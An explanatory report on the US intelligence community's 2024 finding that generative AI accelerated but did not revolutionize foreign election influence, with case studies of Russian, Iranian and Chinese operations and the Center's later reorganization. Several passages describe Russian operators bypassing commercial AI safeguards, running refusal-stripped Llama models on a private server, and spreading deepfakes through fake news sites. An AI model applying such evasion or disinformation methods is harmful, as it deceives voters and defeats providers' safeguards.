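# The Foreign Malign Influence Center's findings on foreign use of generative AI in the 2024 US election

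## The Foreign Malign Influence Center and its 2024 election updates

The Foreign Malign Influence Center is a small unit of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the 18 US intelligence organizations. On 23 September 2024, six weeks before the presidential election, ODNI published *Election Security Update as of Mid-September 2024* (2024), which reported the intelligence community's view that generative AI was improving and speeding up parts of foreign influence operations but had not revolutionized them. This judgment is a useful benchmark for later findings by companies, prosecutors and academics because the analysts who made it had access to secret intelligence and published it during the campaign. An ODNI official who briefed reporters that day called AI "a malign influence accelerant, not yet a revolutionary influence tool", according to Michigan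 Public (2024), so the finding is referred to here as "the accelerant judgment".

### Origins and mandate

Congress created the Center on 20 December 2019, after the intelligence agencies concluded that Russia tried to influence the 2016 election. The Director of National Intelligence did not activate it until 23 September 2022, exactly two years before the update on AI. Both dates come from a Congressional Research Service briefing, *The Intelligence Community's Foreign Malign Influence Center* (2024). The law behind the Center dates from Donald Trump's first term, though news stories often treat the Center as a Biden administration creation of 2022.

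The U.S. Code's *Foreign Malign Influence Center* section requires that the Center be staffed by analysts from every part of the intelligence community and that they have access to everything the government holds on foreign malign influence. The Center is the "primary organization" for analyzing and integrating this material, and it must provide assessments and warnings to policymakers and Congress. Its director reports to the Director of National Intelligence, submits a report to Congress at least once a year, and proposes responses when the president or the Director of National Intelligence asks for them. The section does not require the Center to inform voters, so the public updates of 2024 were a policy choice that later directors are not obliged by the section to continue.

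The Congressional Research Service described three units within the Center. One managed intelligence collection and looked for gaps, another wrote warnings and assessments, and a third dealt with other agencies, civil society and private companies. Jessica Brandt, who had worked on AI and foreign influence at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, was the first director, from 2023 to 2025, according to her Council on Foreign Relations biography. The director also served as Election Threats Executive, who coordinates intelligence work on foreign attempts to influence US elections (Congressional Research Service, 2023). This dual role later became important in the dispute over the Center's record.

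### What the terms mean

An influence operation is an organized effort, often covert, to change what a foreign public believes or does. The Foreign Malign Influence Center's *Foreign Malign Influence (FMI) and Elections* (2024), a primer for the general public, uses "influence campaign" only for a government's long-term efforts to achieve a strategic objective. A single election may be only one part of such a campaign.

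The primer also distinguishes election influence from election interference. Election influence means a foreign government's efforts to shape the outcome or to undermine democratic processes. Election interference means efforts to "degrade or disrupt the United States' ability to hold an election". For example, a false news article about a candidate is influence, while a cyberattack that shuts down voting equipment is interference. This distinction allowed ODNI to report, in the same document, that foreign activity was rising and that no foreign actor had tried to interfere. Perception hacking, the officials' term for a foreign actor falsely claiming to have tampered with the vote, is a borderline case. It counts as influence because no tampering occurred, even though its purpose is to make people believe that interference took place.

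Congress defined foreign malign influence in law as a hostile effort by or for a foreign government to sway American policy, elections or public opinion through "overt or covert means". It named Russia, Iran, North Korea and China and let the Center's director add other countries. The primer's description is narrower because it covers "subversive, undeclared, coercive, and criminal" activities, which leaves out much open propaganda, but broader because it includes non-state actors.

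Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or video on request. The primer warns of deepfakes but does not define them. The term usually means video, audio or images made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. A staged video relies on actors or ordinary editing and may involve no AI. Viewers can seldom tell the two apart, and the September update covered both.

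### How officials decided to issue a warning

The government had a separate procedure for warning people about a particular operation, and the experience of 2016 influenced it. David Kirkpatrick, a *New Yorker* writer who had reported on the Center, described what happened that year in *This agency is trying to protect elections from adversaries*, a Fresh Air radio interview from the last days of the 2024 campaign. He said President Obama learned in the summer of 2016 how large the Russian effort was, but the administration withheld its full extent until after the vote. As best Kirkpatrick understood, Obama and the people around him feared that a forceful statement would look like interference on behalf of Hillary Clinton.

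ODNI's *Overview of the Process for the Executive Branch to Notify the Public* sets out the procedure meant to take that decision out of the hands of a few politicians:

1. When an agency finds relevant foreign intelligence, ODNI convenes a Credibility Assessment Group. Its members are experts from several intelligence agencies, and they judge whether the intelligence is credible.
2. Where appropriate, ODNI passes their assessment to an Experts Group. Senior representatives of the same agencies sit there with colleagues from the Departments of Defense, Justice, Treasury and Homeland Security. They consider whether to notify anyone, and whether to do so publicly or privately.
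3. If the Experts Group recommends a private notification, for example to a candidate whom a foreign actor has targeted, the FBI or the Department of Homeland Security delivers it.
4. If the group recommends a public one, the Director of National Intelligence convenes a Leaders Group. Its members are the attorney general, four cabinet secretaries (Treasury, State, Homeland Security and Defense) and the heads of four agencies: the CIA, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They decide whether to go public, what to disclose and which agency will speak.

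Participants must weigh the protection of intelligence sources, how specific the information is, and whether exposure would weaken the operation. The rules bar partisan considerations and any intent to censor or chill political speech. Kirkpatrick said the career officials applied five tests: whether the intelligence was credible and specific, and whether the effort was foreign, malign in the sense of underhanded, and severe. He said severity was the tricky one to judge.

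Many bogus videos were circulating in October 2024 when officials notified the public about a false video of somebody destroying mail-in ballots in Pennsylvania. Kirkpatrick asked why they had singled this one out, and they answered that they went by the severity of the intelligence behind a case, not the severity of the misinformation. Public notifications were therefore a poor guide to which falsehoods had reached the most people.

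The Experts Group included no political appointees, but they dominated the Leaders Group. Officials told Kirkpatrick that in the previous two years the leaders had never significantly changed a recommendation from the experts. This is some evidence of restraint, though it comes from insiders and covers only one president. Kirkpatrick did not think the arrangement "airtight", since nothing stops a Director of National Intelligence from giving interviews just before a vote.

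### The regular updates

The election security updates had a different purpose. A notification concerned one operation and followed from a decision about that case, whereas an update surveyed what Russia, Iran, China and others were doing and came out on a schedule. From late July the headings counted down the days to the election, from 100 to 15. ODNI issued six between July and October:

- 9 July: the opening survey. Haines (2024), in *Statement from Director of National Intelligence Avril Haines*, used the launch to draw attention to Iranian government actors who posed as activists online and encouraged protests over the war in Gaza.
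- 29 July: ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Late-July 2024* (2024), on the commercial firms and the witting or unwitting Americans through whom foreign governments hid their role.
- 6 September: ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Early September 2024* (2024), on rising influence activity, with Russia the most active and no sign of interference.
- 23 September: the update on generative AI.
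- 7 October: ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Early October 2024* (2024), on races for Congress and for state and local office.
- 21 October: ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Late October 2024* (2024), on the weeks between the vote and the inauguration, including possible foreign attempts to incite violence.

Kirkpatrick thought the regular briefings were "really quite radical for the intelligence agencies" but wanted more from them, because officials rarely gave details. Each update is a page or two of conclusions, with few examples and almost no explanation of the analysts' reasoning.

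According to Brandt's biography, the Center under her leadership had a process for applying the intelligence agencies' media forensics to AI-enabled campaigns against US elections. Media forensics is the technical examination of recordings or images for signs of fabrication or alteration. The biography doesn't describe the steps or results of the process, and as a career summary it is not a neutral source on how well the process worked.

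The October update gives an example of such work. Analysts examined electronic media connected with false claims that the Democratic vice-presidential candidate, Tim Walz, had broken the law earlier in his career. They attributed the material to Russian influence actors partly because it showed "several indicators of manipulation" that matched Russian tactics from the same election cycle. ODNI did not say whether AI had played any part, and it did not publish the indicators, so outsiders could not repeat the analysis.

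### Gabbard's reorganization and the dispute over politicization

On 20 August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, Trump's Director of National Intelligence, announced a reorganization of her office called "ODNI 2.0". In a fact sheet issued for the launch, ODNI said it was "refocusing" the Center and moving its core functions to the National Intelligence Council, which writes the intelligence community's long-range analysis, and to ODNI's Mission Integration branch. ODNI estimated that this would save $7 million or more a year, about one percent of the $700 million that Gabbard expected to save from the whole plan, which suggests that the Center was small.

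Gabbard first argued that the Center was redundant because, according to the fact sheet, parts of the National Intelligence Council and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center already monitored foreign efforts to influence Americans. Emerson Brooking, who studies disinformation at the Atlantic Council, a think tank, disagreed in Newsday, saying, "It wasn’t redundant, it was supposed to solve for redundancy." The statute supports him, since Congress gave the Center the job of integrating intelligence that many agencies collect. Gabbard could still argue that the National Intelligence Council would integrate it just as well, but the fact sheet does not make that argument. By then the administration had already disbanded the FBI's task force on foreign influence, closed the State Department's counter-disinformation office and made deep cuts at CISA.

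The second charge, from Gabbard's office, was that the Biden administration had used the Center and its predecessors to justify suppressing free speech, and that a relationship of several years with social media companies "may have been used to weaponize intelligence against Americans". Its one concrete example dates from October 2020, when Twitter removed a *New York Post* story about a laptop belonging to Joe Biden's son Hunter. The fact sheet alleges that shortly before the removal, the Center, "then the Election Threats Executive", had coordinated with Twitter, Facebook and Google on their responses to the story.

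This is weak support for a charge against the Center. In October 2020 the Center was still two years from opening, and its link to these events is a post that its director later also held. Trump was president at the time, so nothing that happened then can show what the Biden administration did with the Center. ODNI cited no document and did not say what, if anything, officials had asked the companies to do. Contact alone proves little, because the notification framework openly provides for sharing intelligence with the private sector. A request to remove a lawful news story would be more serious, but the fact sheet contains no such allegation.

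Just Security's *What Just Happened?*, a commentary on a national security law site, criticized the decision, arguing that the Center never recommended censoring any source and never told citizens what to believe. It also pointed out that the Center had publicized Iran's efforts to damage Trump's candidacy, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the office was working against him. These points answer the charge as it applies to the published updates, but they don't rule out improper private contacts. Gabbard was also not alone in her concern about civil liberties. In November 2024, the Congressional Research Service had already suggested that Congress ask how well the agencies were protecting Americans' rights, since foreign campaigns run through ordinary American debate. The reaction in Congress followed party lines. Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence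 Committee, praised the cuts, while Senator Mark Warner, its senior Democrat, doubted that Gabbard would carry them out without politicizing intelligence.

### The Center's legal status

Just Security wrote that Gabbard had "dismantled" the Center, and Brooking said she was terminating it "in all but name". ODNI's milder word matters legally because the statute allows a Director of National Intelligence to terminate the Center only after 31 December 2028, and only after sending the intelligence committees and the defense appropriations subcommittees a detailed account of which offices can and will take over its functions. The Center continues after that date unless a director terminates it, although news reports sometimes call the date a sunset. The statutory section sets no minimum staff or budget, so a director can greatly shrink the Center without formally closing it.

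Congress has considered closing the Center sooner. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report to Accompany S. 2342, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), from the month before Gabbard's announcement, describes a bill that would have required a plan for the Center's termination within 90 days of enactment. The part of the final law that reorganizes ODNI, in U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), omits that provision but ends two other units, the National Counterproliferation and Biosecurity Center and the Office of Engagement. In August 2026, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) listed offices for repeal, including several from the earlier bill but not the Foreign Malign Influence Center. Based on this record, the Center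 still exists in law, while other parts of ODNI do its work.

The notification framework remained in place after the reorganization, at least formally. Before the 2026 midterms, Gabbard gave the duties of Election Threats Executive jointly to Dave Mastro of the National Intelligence Council and James Cangialosi of the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, according to The Record's *ODNI taps officials to coordinate response to foreign election threats*. They told congressional aides that ODNI would follow the existing framework. Warner asked how a warning would reach local election officials after the cuts at CISA. By October 2026, Jay Clayton was the intelligence chief, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Russia targets Democrats and Ukraine supporters ahead of midterms*, and that month's assessment of foreign activity went to Congress in classified form. The public heard about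 it from Warner and Representative Jim Himes. *Democrat lawmakers say Russia is aiming to undermine party ahead of midterms* (Matishak, 2026) covers their remarks to reporters.

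## What the intelligence agencies reported about AI in 2024

The agencies' view of AI changed little during the campaign, but officials disclosed it in pieces, some in writing and some only in press briefings. Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, set out the basic claim before the updates began, in a written statement for a Senate hearing on 15 May (ODNI, 2024). She said AI let foreign influence actors produce convincing, tailored messages more efficiently, at greater scale and adapted to other languages and cultures. Her example was an audio recording from Slovakia in which a candidate seemed to discuss rigging the September 2023 parliamentary election with a journalist. The recording quickly proved to be a fake with signs of AI manipulation, but it came out two days before the vote, when Slovak law bars campaigning and media commentary on the election.

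### From July to early September

At the first briefing, on 9 July, an official called AI "a malign influence accelerant" that helped foreign actors tailor synthetic audio and video faster and more convincingly, according to The Washington Times (2024). Analysts were watching for deepfakes of politicians and for floods of false material meant to make people doubt what is real. The official gave two examples from abroad. In Taiwan, the agencies thought China was probably responsible for dozens of online videos in which AI-generated newscasters read from a book of alleged scandals involving a former president. AI may also have written the book. In India, millions of people clicked on AI-generated ads that showed Prime Minister Narendra Modi and other politicians discussing controversial issues.

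The written July update contained the same two cases, according to GovCon Wire's *IC Gearing Up to Fight New Election Security Threats* (2024). Neither outlet reported a foreign sponsor behind the Indian ads, so only the Taiwanese case was clearly a foreign government's operation.

An official also said that day that Russia was using AI to create voice messages in Southern or Midwestern accents for particular US regions, according to Scripps News' *Intelligence officials warn Russia is a ‘preeminent threat’ to US elections* (2024). ODNI did not describe these messages in its later updates, and their number and content remain unknown.

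ODNI did not mention AI in its 29 July update. It reported that Chinese government entities were working with a technology company to create content "more efficiently", and that Russian firms had "improved tools" for tailoring content to Americans. Both descriptions could refer to AI or to ordinary marketing software.

On 6 September ODNI mentioned AI only once, reporting that Iran was running covert social media operations with fake personas and "using AI to help publish inauthentic news articles". In the same document, it named Russia as the most active foreign influence threat but did not connect it to AI. On 23 September ODNI reported that Russia had generated more AI content about the election than Iran or China, but said its judgments on the three countries' activities had not changed since 6 September. The agencies were therefore probably disclosing more of what they already knew rather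 than reporting a sudden Russian turn to AI.

### The accelerant judgment in writing and in speech

In the 23 September update, ODNI wrote that generative AI was helping to "improve and accelerate aspects of foreign influence operations" but that the intelligence community had so far "not seen it revolutionize such operations". The word "aspects" limits the claimed benefit to parts of the work, such as translation. The agencies reported only that they had not observed a revolution, which is a weaker claim than that none had taken place.

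ODNI did not define "revolutionize". The closest thing to a definition is in a September story in The Washington Times (2024), which paraphrased officials as saying AI had changed the speed of influence campaigns but not overhauled how foreign actors develop them.

The better-known phrase, "not yet a revolutionary influence tool", comes from an official speaking to reporters, not from the document. The official explained that "information operations are the threat, and AI is an enabler", as quoted in Connecticut Public's *U.S. officials say Russia is embracing AI for its election influence efforts* (2024). The noun "accelerant" also comes from the briefings. The spoken "not yet" suggests that officials expected a change, which the document's "thus far" leaves open.

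Officials had earlier described the use of AI in elections overseas, and in September one of them presented its use in the US as new, saying that "this is now happening here". That is hard to reconcile with the July remark about regional accents or the 6 September clause on Iran, since both already concerned American audiences.

### The three conditions

ODNI wrote that the risk to US elections from foreign AI content depended on the ability of foreign actors to do three things:

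- overcome the restrictions built into many AI tools and remain undetected;
- develop sophisticated models of their own;
- target and distribute the content strategically.

The restrictions are the safeguards that make commercial AI services refuse some requests. An operator who gets around them may still lose the account if the provider notices. "Remain undetected" could mean undetected by the provider, by forensic analysts or by the audience, and ODNI did not say which. Connecticut Public took the phrase to mean getting past the safeguards without being caught.

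In writing, ODNI joined the three conditions with "and", but the official who presented them to reporters said "or", as quoted by The Washington Times and in CyberScoop's *Adversaries’ generative AI use isn’t fooling the masses* (2024). On a strict reading, "and" means that foreign actors would have to meet all three conditions before the risk became serious, while "or" means that any one would be enough.

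The first two conditions are alternatives, because a government with a good model of its own doesn't need to bypass the safeguards on someone else's. Distribution is necessary in either case, because content that nobody sees cannot influence a vote. The most sensible interpretation is therefore that the danger grows when an actor can both make good material and put it in front of voters. The list leaves out openly released models, which anyone could already download and run privately in 2024. An operator using one avoids a provider's monitoring and doesn't have to develop a model.

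ODNI listed several ways foreign actors might introduce deceptive AI content into public debate. One was "laundering material through prominent figures", so that Americans would get it from someone they already followed. Foreign actors might also publish it through fake social media accounts or websites posing as legitimate news outlets. They might also release supposed "leaks" of content that looked sensitive or controversial, which nobody would expect an official source to confirm.

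The agencies were watching for these things as the election approached, but had not necessarily seen them happen. In its country findings, ODNI connected AI content only with fake accounts and fake news sites. It gave no example of a prominent American passing on AI-generated material or of an AI-generated leak.

### Russia, Iran and China

Russia had "generated the most AI content related to the election" of the three countries the agencies followed most closely, ODNI wrote. This content included text, images, audio and video, and some of it depicted or discussed prominent US figures. The content fitted Russia's broader effort to help Trump and denigrate Kamala Harris and the Democratic Party, including through conspiracy theories, and it emphasized divisive issues such as immigration. ODNI added that the extent to which the content had been released and spread online "varies". If Russia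 did not release some of it, the analysts presumably learned of those items through intelligence collection, which outside researchers could not have matched.

Iranian actors used AI to help generate social media posts and to write fake articles for websites that claimed to be real news outlets. The posts and articles, in English and Spanish, targeted voters across the political spectrum on polarizing subjects such as the Israel-Gaza conflict and the presidential candidates.

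Officials' most concrete account of how AI helped a foreign actor concerned Iran's Spanish-language material. An official told reporters that generative AI helps "to overcome various language barriers", according to The Pulse of NH's *Russia and Iran using AI to influence US election* (2024). The Spanish material dealt with immigration, as Lyngaas reported in *US intel says AI is boosting, but not revolutionizing, foreign efforts* (2024). Iran had chosen that theme because it saw the issue as divisive in the United States.

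ODNI reported that China was using AI to shape global views of China and amplify divisive American political issues, "but not for any specific operations targeting U.S. election outcomes". Pro-China actors had used AI-generated news anchors and fake accounts with AI-generated profile pictures to sow division over drug use, immigration and abortion. CyberScoop paraphrased officials as saying they had not seen China-linked actors use AI to target or influence US elections, which is a broader claim than the written finding.

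China did try to influence the 2024 elections by other means. ODNI reported on 6 September that China was focusing on "down-ballot" races, those below the presidential contest. On 7 October ODNI wrote that China was seeking to influence congressional races in which it saw a candidate of either party as a threat to its core interests, especially over Taiwan. ODNI did not mention AI in that document. The findings are compatible if China worked against particular candidates without using AI, or used it without the agencies noticing.

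The distinction is narrow, however, because a fake account that posts about abortion shortly before an election could affect a close race even if its operators favor no candidate. Whether such an account counts as "targeting election outcomes" therefore depends on what analysts believe about Chinese intentions, and ODNI published none of the evidence for that belief.

The September update also covered material that AI had not generated. Foreign actors, especially Russia, were using "less sophisticated means" or AI only to enhance existing content. The examples were a staged video that falsely accused Harris of a hit-and-run, and altered videos of her speeches. An official said Russian actors may have altered the speech videos with AI or with ordinary editing tools, according to Connecticut Public. Evidently the agencies could not always tell whether the actors had used AI, or did not want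 to disclose it.

### The reasons officials gave

ODNI did not say in writing how close foreign actors had come to meeting the three conditions, but an official said at the briefing that they were "behind in each of these three areas." CyberScoop noted that officials offered few details about why. The officials also did not specify what the actors were behind, or by how much. The assessment is unlikely to have applied equally to all three countries. Lyngaas reported that Russia was described at the same briefing as "a much more sophisticated actor in the influence space in general", with a better understanding of which states to target.

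The official also said that the AI content was "not as believable as you might expect" and could often be identified "with various tools". This was part of the reason for calling AI an accelerant. The evidence is relevant but has two problems.

Analysts who find fakes with detection tools learn mostly about the fakes that those tools can catch. Better fakes may escape notice, which would make the tools seem more reliable, and the fakes cruder, than they are. An agency could solve this problem if it had secret intelligence from inside an operation showing which items the operation's staff had made with AI. It could then run the tools on those items and count the misses. Officials did not say whether anyone had done this.

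Voters scrolling through a feed also don't run forensic software, so they may still believe AI-generated content that a tool can identify. That month, Clint Watts of Microsoft's Threat Analysis Center told a cybersecurity conference that crowds were "remarkably brilliant about detecting deepfakes" but that people tended to be fooled when they were alone, The Washington Times reported. He also thought that subtle changes to real video deceived viewers better than fully AI-generated content. His remarks support the officials on public deepfakes but are less reassuring about private messages, such as the voice messages in regional accents that an official had described in July.

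Low quality is also a better explanation for video and audio than for text. A deepfake has to imitate a familiar face or voice, whereas a social media post in Spanish only has to read naturally. Officials said foreign actors were using AI for translation.

### Volume, reach and persuasion

ODNI published no count of AI items, no confidence levels and no estimate of how many Americans had seen the content. Formal intelligence assessments often rate confidence in their main judgments as low, moderate or high, so readers can judge how good the underlying information is. Without these ratings or any numbers, outsiders can't tell whether Russia's lead was wide or narrow, or whether it partly reflected closer surveillance of Russian operators than of Iranian or Chinese ones.

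Officials declined to discuss the scope or impact of the efforts. According to CyberScoop, they said that such an analysis would in part require them to monitor social media activity that the First Amendment protects. This is a serious reason not to measure reach, but it is a weaker explanation for the lack of production figures, since counting what Russian operators made would not require watching Americans. An official had given a more practical reason in July, when Scripps News asked whether online influence campaigns had increased since the June presidential debate. The official replied that tracking the flow of such information was "fairly difficult".

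The finding that Russia generated the most AI content is therefore about production. Before an item can affect an election, an operator has to release it, people or platforms have to spread it, and voters have to see it and change their minds or behavior. In 2020, operatives working for the Chinese and Iranian governments prepared AI-generated content for the last weeks of the presidential campaign but chose not to release it, according to earlier CNN reporting that Lyngaas cited. A count of generated content would include those items, although they reached no voters.

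The number of posts is an especially poor guide to their reach when AI makes them easy to produce. If an operator generates 10,000 posts and 50 people see each one, the posts get 500,000 views in total. A single Russian-made video that claimed to show Harris supporters attacking someone at a Trump rally drew at least 1.5 million views on X, according to Microsoft figures that Lyngaas cited in a passage on older techniques such as staging. That is at least three times the total for the 10,000 hypothetical posts.

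View counts don't measure persuasion, because they include people who watched a video to debunk it and people who had already decided how to vote. ODNI's wording supports the claim that Russia produced the most AI content of the three countries, but it doesn't establish whether that content reached the most voters or changed any votes.

### The October forecast and the classified review

ODNI addressed AI once more before the election, in its late October update. It predicted that foreign influence efforts would intensify, especially on social media, and that foreign actors would probably use AI to create or enhance some of the posts. The prediction was safe because the agencies had already reported such posts in September and ODNI did not say how many to expect. The update did not change the judgment that AI was an accelerant.

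After the vote, the agencies reviewed the whole campaign in a classified assessment, "Foreign Threats to the 2024 US Election". It is dated 21 January 2025, the day after Trump's inauguration, according to a July 2026 letter from House Intelligence Committee Democrats (2026) to William Pulte, then acting Director of National Intelligence.

The public knows of the contents only through anonymous sources. Matishak (2026), in *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found*, reported that the agencies had found no evidence that any foreign adversary successfully interfered in the election. Russia, Iran and China had all run influence campaigns. Russia's was the most significant and favored Trump over Harris, while China had targeted specific races.

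These conclusions agree with the public updates of 2024. If "interfered" has its narrow official meaning here, the main finding is about the conduct of the election, not whether influence campaigns persuaded anyone. None of the reported findings deals with AI, so they give no reason to confirm or revise the judgment that AI was an accelerant of foreign influence.

The House Intelligence Committee Democrats complained that ODNI had not released a redacted version, although the law requires publication within 60 days of the end of a federal election cycle. ODNI was also slow to publish its review of the 2022 elections, releasing the public version on 18 December 2023, more than 13 months after the vote (ODNI 2023). In September 2026 sources told Matishak that they expected a public version of the 2024 review soon, and ODNI did not respond to his request for comment. By early December 2026,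 25 months after the election, there were no news reports of its release.

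## What companies, researchers and sanctions documents showed about the operations

ODNI described foreign use of AI country by country but named almost no operations. Most of the detail came from technology companies that caught operators using their services, fact-checkers and private researchers who traced individual fakes, and the Treasury Department, which published allegations when it imposed sanctions after the election. Most of what they found fits ODNI's judgment that AI was an accelerant. Russia is the hardest case, partly because experts disagreed about whether one of the most-watched fakes of the campaign involved AI.

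### The hit-and-run video

Someone registered the web address kbsf-tv.com on 20 August 2024. On 2 September a story appeared there under the name "KBSF San Francisco News", with a video in which a woman calling herself Alicia Brown said Kamala Harris had hit her with a car in 2011 and driven away. A voice-over added that she never walked again. The PolitiFact fact-check *No proof Kamala Harris injured a person in 2011 car crash* (Czopek and Tuquero, 2024) found that the federal register of television stations did not list KBSF and that the San Francisco police had no report of such a crash. The picture of a damaged car came from a 2018 accident in Guam, and the X-rays came from medical journals.

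The next morning, an account in a pro-Trump "meme" network and several paying X subscribers began sharing the story. One of their posts drew more than 1.8 million views. According to the Daily Herald's *Russians made video falsely accusing Harris of hit-and-run, Microsoft says*, posts featuring the video had 7 million views on X alone within about two weeks, and some accounts spreading it had up to half a million followers.

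In *Russia leverages cyber proxies and Volga Flood assets in expansive influence efforts* (2024), Microsoft attributed the video to Storm-1516, its name for a Russia-linked group known for such forgeries, and said an on-screen actor had played the victim. It had described the group's usual method in April, in *Russian US election interference targets support for Ukraine after slow start*. Someone poses as a whistleblower or citizen journalist in a video, and covertly managed websites report on it as if they were independent. Russian officials, expatriates and sympathizers then spread the reports until Americans repeat them without knowing the source. In the San Francisco case, American partisans did much of this spreading.

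None of this required generative AI. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Czopek and Tuquero that the interview was most likely "simply staged". Siwei Lyu of the University at Buffalo heard sighs and slurred sounds that AI models had difficulty producing, and saw none of the inconsistencies in teeth that are often a sign of AI video. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 969* lists the video as a deepfake with AI-generated testimony, but the forensic examinations and Microsoft's account that the video used an actor are better evidence than that listing.

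The case confirms ODNI's finding that Russia also relied on less sophisticated means. Microsoft concluded more broadly from it, in *Russia, Iran, and China continue influence campaigns in final weeks* (2024), that older techniques had "much more impact and reach" than AI content. For contrast, it described a Russian deepfake in which AI-generated audio made Harris say that Trump could not "even die with dignity". That video got tens of thousands of views on X after a correspondent for RT, the Russian state broadcaster, posted it.

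Two videos are weak evidence for that conclusion, and they had different distributors, so the gap in views may have little to do with how they were made. At least one AI fake also seems to have done better. The Washington Post, in a story reprinted by the Sun Journal, counted an audio deepfake of Barack Obama among the most viral Russian fakes aimed at Harris, citing Microsoft and NewsGuard, a company that tracks disinformation. In the recording, Obama's faked voice seemed to imply that Democrats had ordered the July attempt on Trump's life. The Post gave no view count, but the recording's success would fit Microsoft's observation in April that AI audio had more impact than AI video.

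### The accusations against Tim Walz

In October 2024 at least four separate false claims circulated that Walz had sexually abused students or other minors when he was a teacher, according to CBS News' *Russian disinformation groups promoting false claims about Gov. Tim Walz, experts say* (2024). Darren Linvill, co-director of Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub, connected at least two of them to Storm-1516. The first came on 5 October, when John Mark Dougan, a former Florida sheriff's deputy living in Russia, livestreamed an interview with an anonymous man who said he had been an exchange student from Kazakhstan. The State Department and the exchange program had no record of any such student in the area's schools between 2000 and 2020. Two of the other claims came from X accounts with no known link to Russia.

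The most successful fake was a 16 October video of a man posing as a former student at Walz's school. Microsoft reported that it drew nearly 5 million views on X in less than a day. The Post found the real former student, who said he had never met Walz. Microsoft attributed the video to Storm-1516 with moderate confidence, and ODNI also blamed Russia in its late October update.

Nobody has established what part AI played. NewsGuard thought the speaker was probably an AI-generated persona. One expert consulted for *Deepfake or cheapfake?*, a fact-check by the Australian news agency AAP, pointed to abrupt zooms between sentences and eyebrows that moved out of step with the speech. Farid disagreed and told CBS News that he saw an impersonator and no AI. Defense One's *Adversaries will aim to ‘stoke societal unrest’ after Election Day, officials warn* (2024) reported that intelligence analysts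 examined the video with "internal and commercial tools", but Newsday (2024) noted that officials at the press briefing did not call it AI-made either. Most of these observations would be consistent with a filmed actor whose face or voice someone later altered, though no one has published proof of that.

The disagreement weakens two arguments for the accelerant judgment. In September, an official told reporters that various tools could often identify AI content. A month later, analysts who had such tools would not say publicly whether AI had been used in a video that millions had watched. Microsoft's comparison of old and new techniques is also less secure, because the result depends on whether the Walz video counts as AI-made. If its makers used AI, an AI fake collected in one day more than two-thirds of the views that the hit-and-run posts collected in two weeks.

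### The sanctions on the Center for Geopolitical Expertise

On 31 December 2024 the Treasury sanctioned the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow institute founded by the nationalist ideologue Aleksandr Dugin, and its director, Valery Korovin. The department's *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia That Attempted to Interfere* alleges that the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, directed and financed the institute's work against the US election. Staff used generative AI tools to produce false stories quickly and distributed them across at least 100 websites that imitated news outlets, so that the sites seemed to corroborate one another. They also built their own server for the AI tools and the content, because foreign hosting services would have blocked them. GRU money helped pay for the websites, the server and rent for the apartment that housed it.

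The Treasury also alleged that the institute had manipulated a video containing baseless accusations against a vice-presidential candidate. GZERO Media's *Questions remain after sanctions on a Russian disinformation network* noted that the Treasury did not name the candidate, but the description fits the Walz video. In its press release, the Treasury said the institute did this "in addition to" using generative AI, which does not settle the dispute about how the video was made.

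Sanctions are an administrative decision, not a court's finding, and the Treasury published no evidence with them. The best public support for its claims is the Post's October 2024 story, based on more than 150 Russian documents that a European intelligence service had obtained. According to the documents, a GRU officer paid Dougan, who had trouble getting access to Western AI systems in the spring of 2024 and pressed Korovin to pay for a server that could generate its own content. The server began operating that summer. Dougan denied any connection with Russian intelligence and said the documents must be fabricated. Korovin and Dugin also rejected the allegations. The Treasury's account agrees closely with the Post's, but US officials may have seen the same documents, so the two accounts may not be independent.

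The Treasury's allegations, if right, add substantially to ODNI's finding. In September ODNI had attributed the most AI content to Russia in general, while the Treasury identified an organization, who paid for it and how it produced its content. The case also illustrates how AI acted as an "accelerant", though by Linvill's account it was only one of several tools that made the work faster. He told PolitiFact that a handful of people could now fabricate and spread a story in a couple of days, thanks to "everything from email and automatic payments systems to AI".

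The AI-written articles seem to have found few readers. Recorded Future, a cybersecurity company that calls the network CopyCop, counted 120 new websites registered in three days in May 2024. The network modified articles from real news outlets and republished them within 24 hours under the names of more than 1,000 invented journalists, according to Recorded Future (2024). By early June this material had received "little to no amplification" on social media, the company found. Its analysts expected more from targeted stories, which people had probably written. The bulk articles mainly made the sites look like working newspapers, so that the operators could later use them to plant a scandal.

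The server may explain only part of the audience growth that NewsGuard reported. McKenzie Sadeghi, a researcher there, told the Post that the network's output increased sharply after the server started up, and that its audience grew from 37.7 million views in May to 64 million by October. NewsGuard later linked Dougan to 171 websites and 67 million views. The hit-and-run posts and the Walz video together drew about 12 million views on X, which is nearly half of the 26 million increase between May and October if NewsGuard counted both. One of them was staged without AI, and experts disagree about whether the other used it. The approaching election would also have brought the network more attention.

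### Whether a private server meets the second condition

The second of ODNI's three conditions was that foreign actors develop their own sophisticated models. That means gathering data and training a model, which takes far more money and skill than running a downloaded one on a server.

The available evidence suggests that the Russian operators only ran a downloaded model. Recorded Future concluded in *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) that the network was likely using one or both of two "uncensored" versions of Llama 3, a model that Meta had released for anyone to download. Someone had modified these versions to remove the model's tendency to refuse requests. Both were small, with 8 billion parameters, the values a model learns in training.

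Recorded Future's evidence included a February 2025 article on one of the sites that still contained a chatbot's remark that its knowledge ended in January 2023. Dougan also displayed code in a French television interview that calls a program for running models locally, and he mentioned an uncensored Llama model at a Moscow roundtable. The identification of the two versions is less certain, because the company picked them partly for being the most popular. The evidence also comes from 2025, and the server may have run a different model during the campaign.

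The operators came closest to developing a model when they planned to fine-tune one, by training an existing model further on selected material. Dougan said he had asked TASS, the Russian state news agency, for articles to use. In January 2025 he complained that there were "no very good models" for amplifying Russian news. The leftover chatbot text supports his complaint about quality. Recorded Future noted that removing a model's safeguards can make it worse at following instructions.

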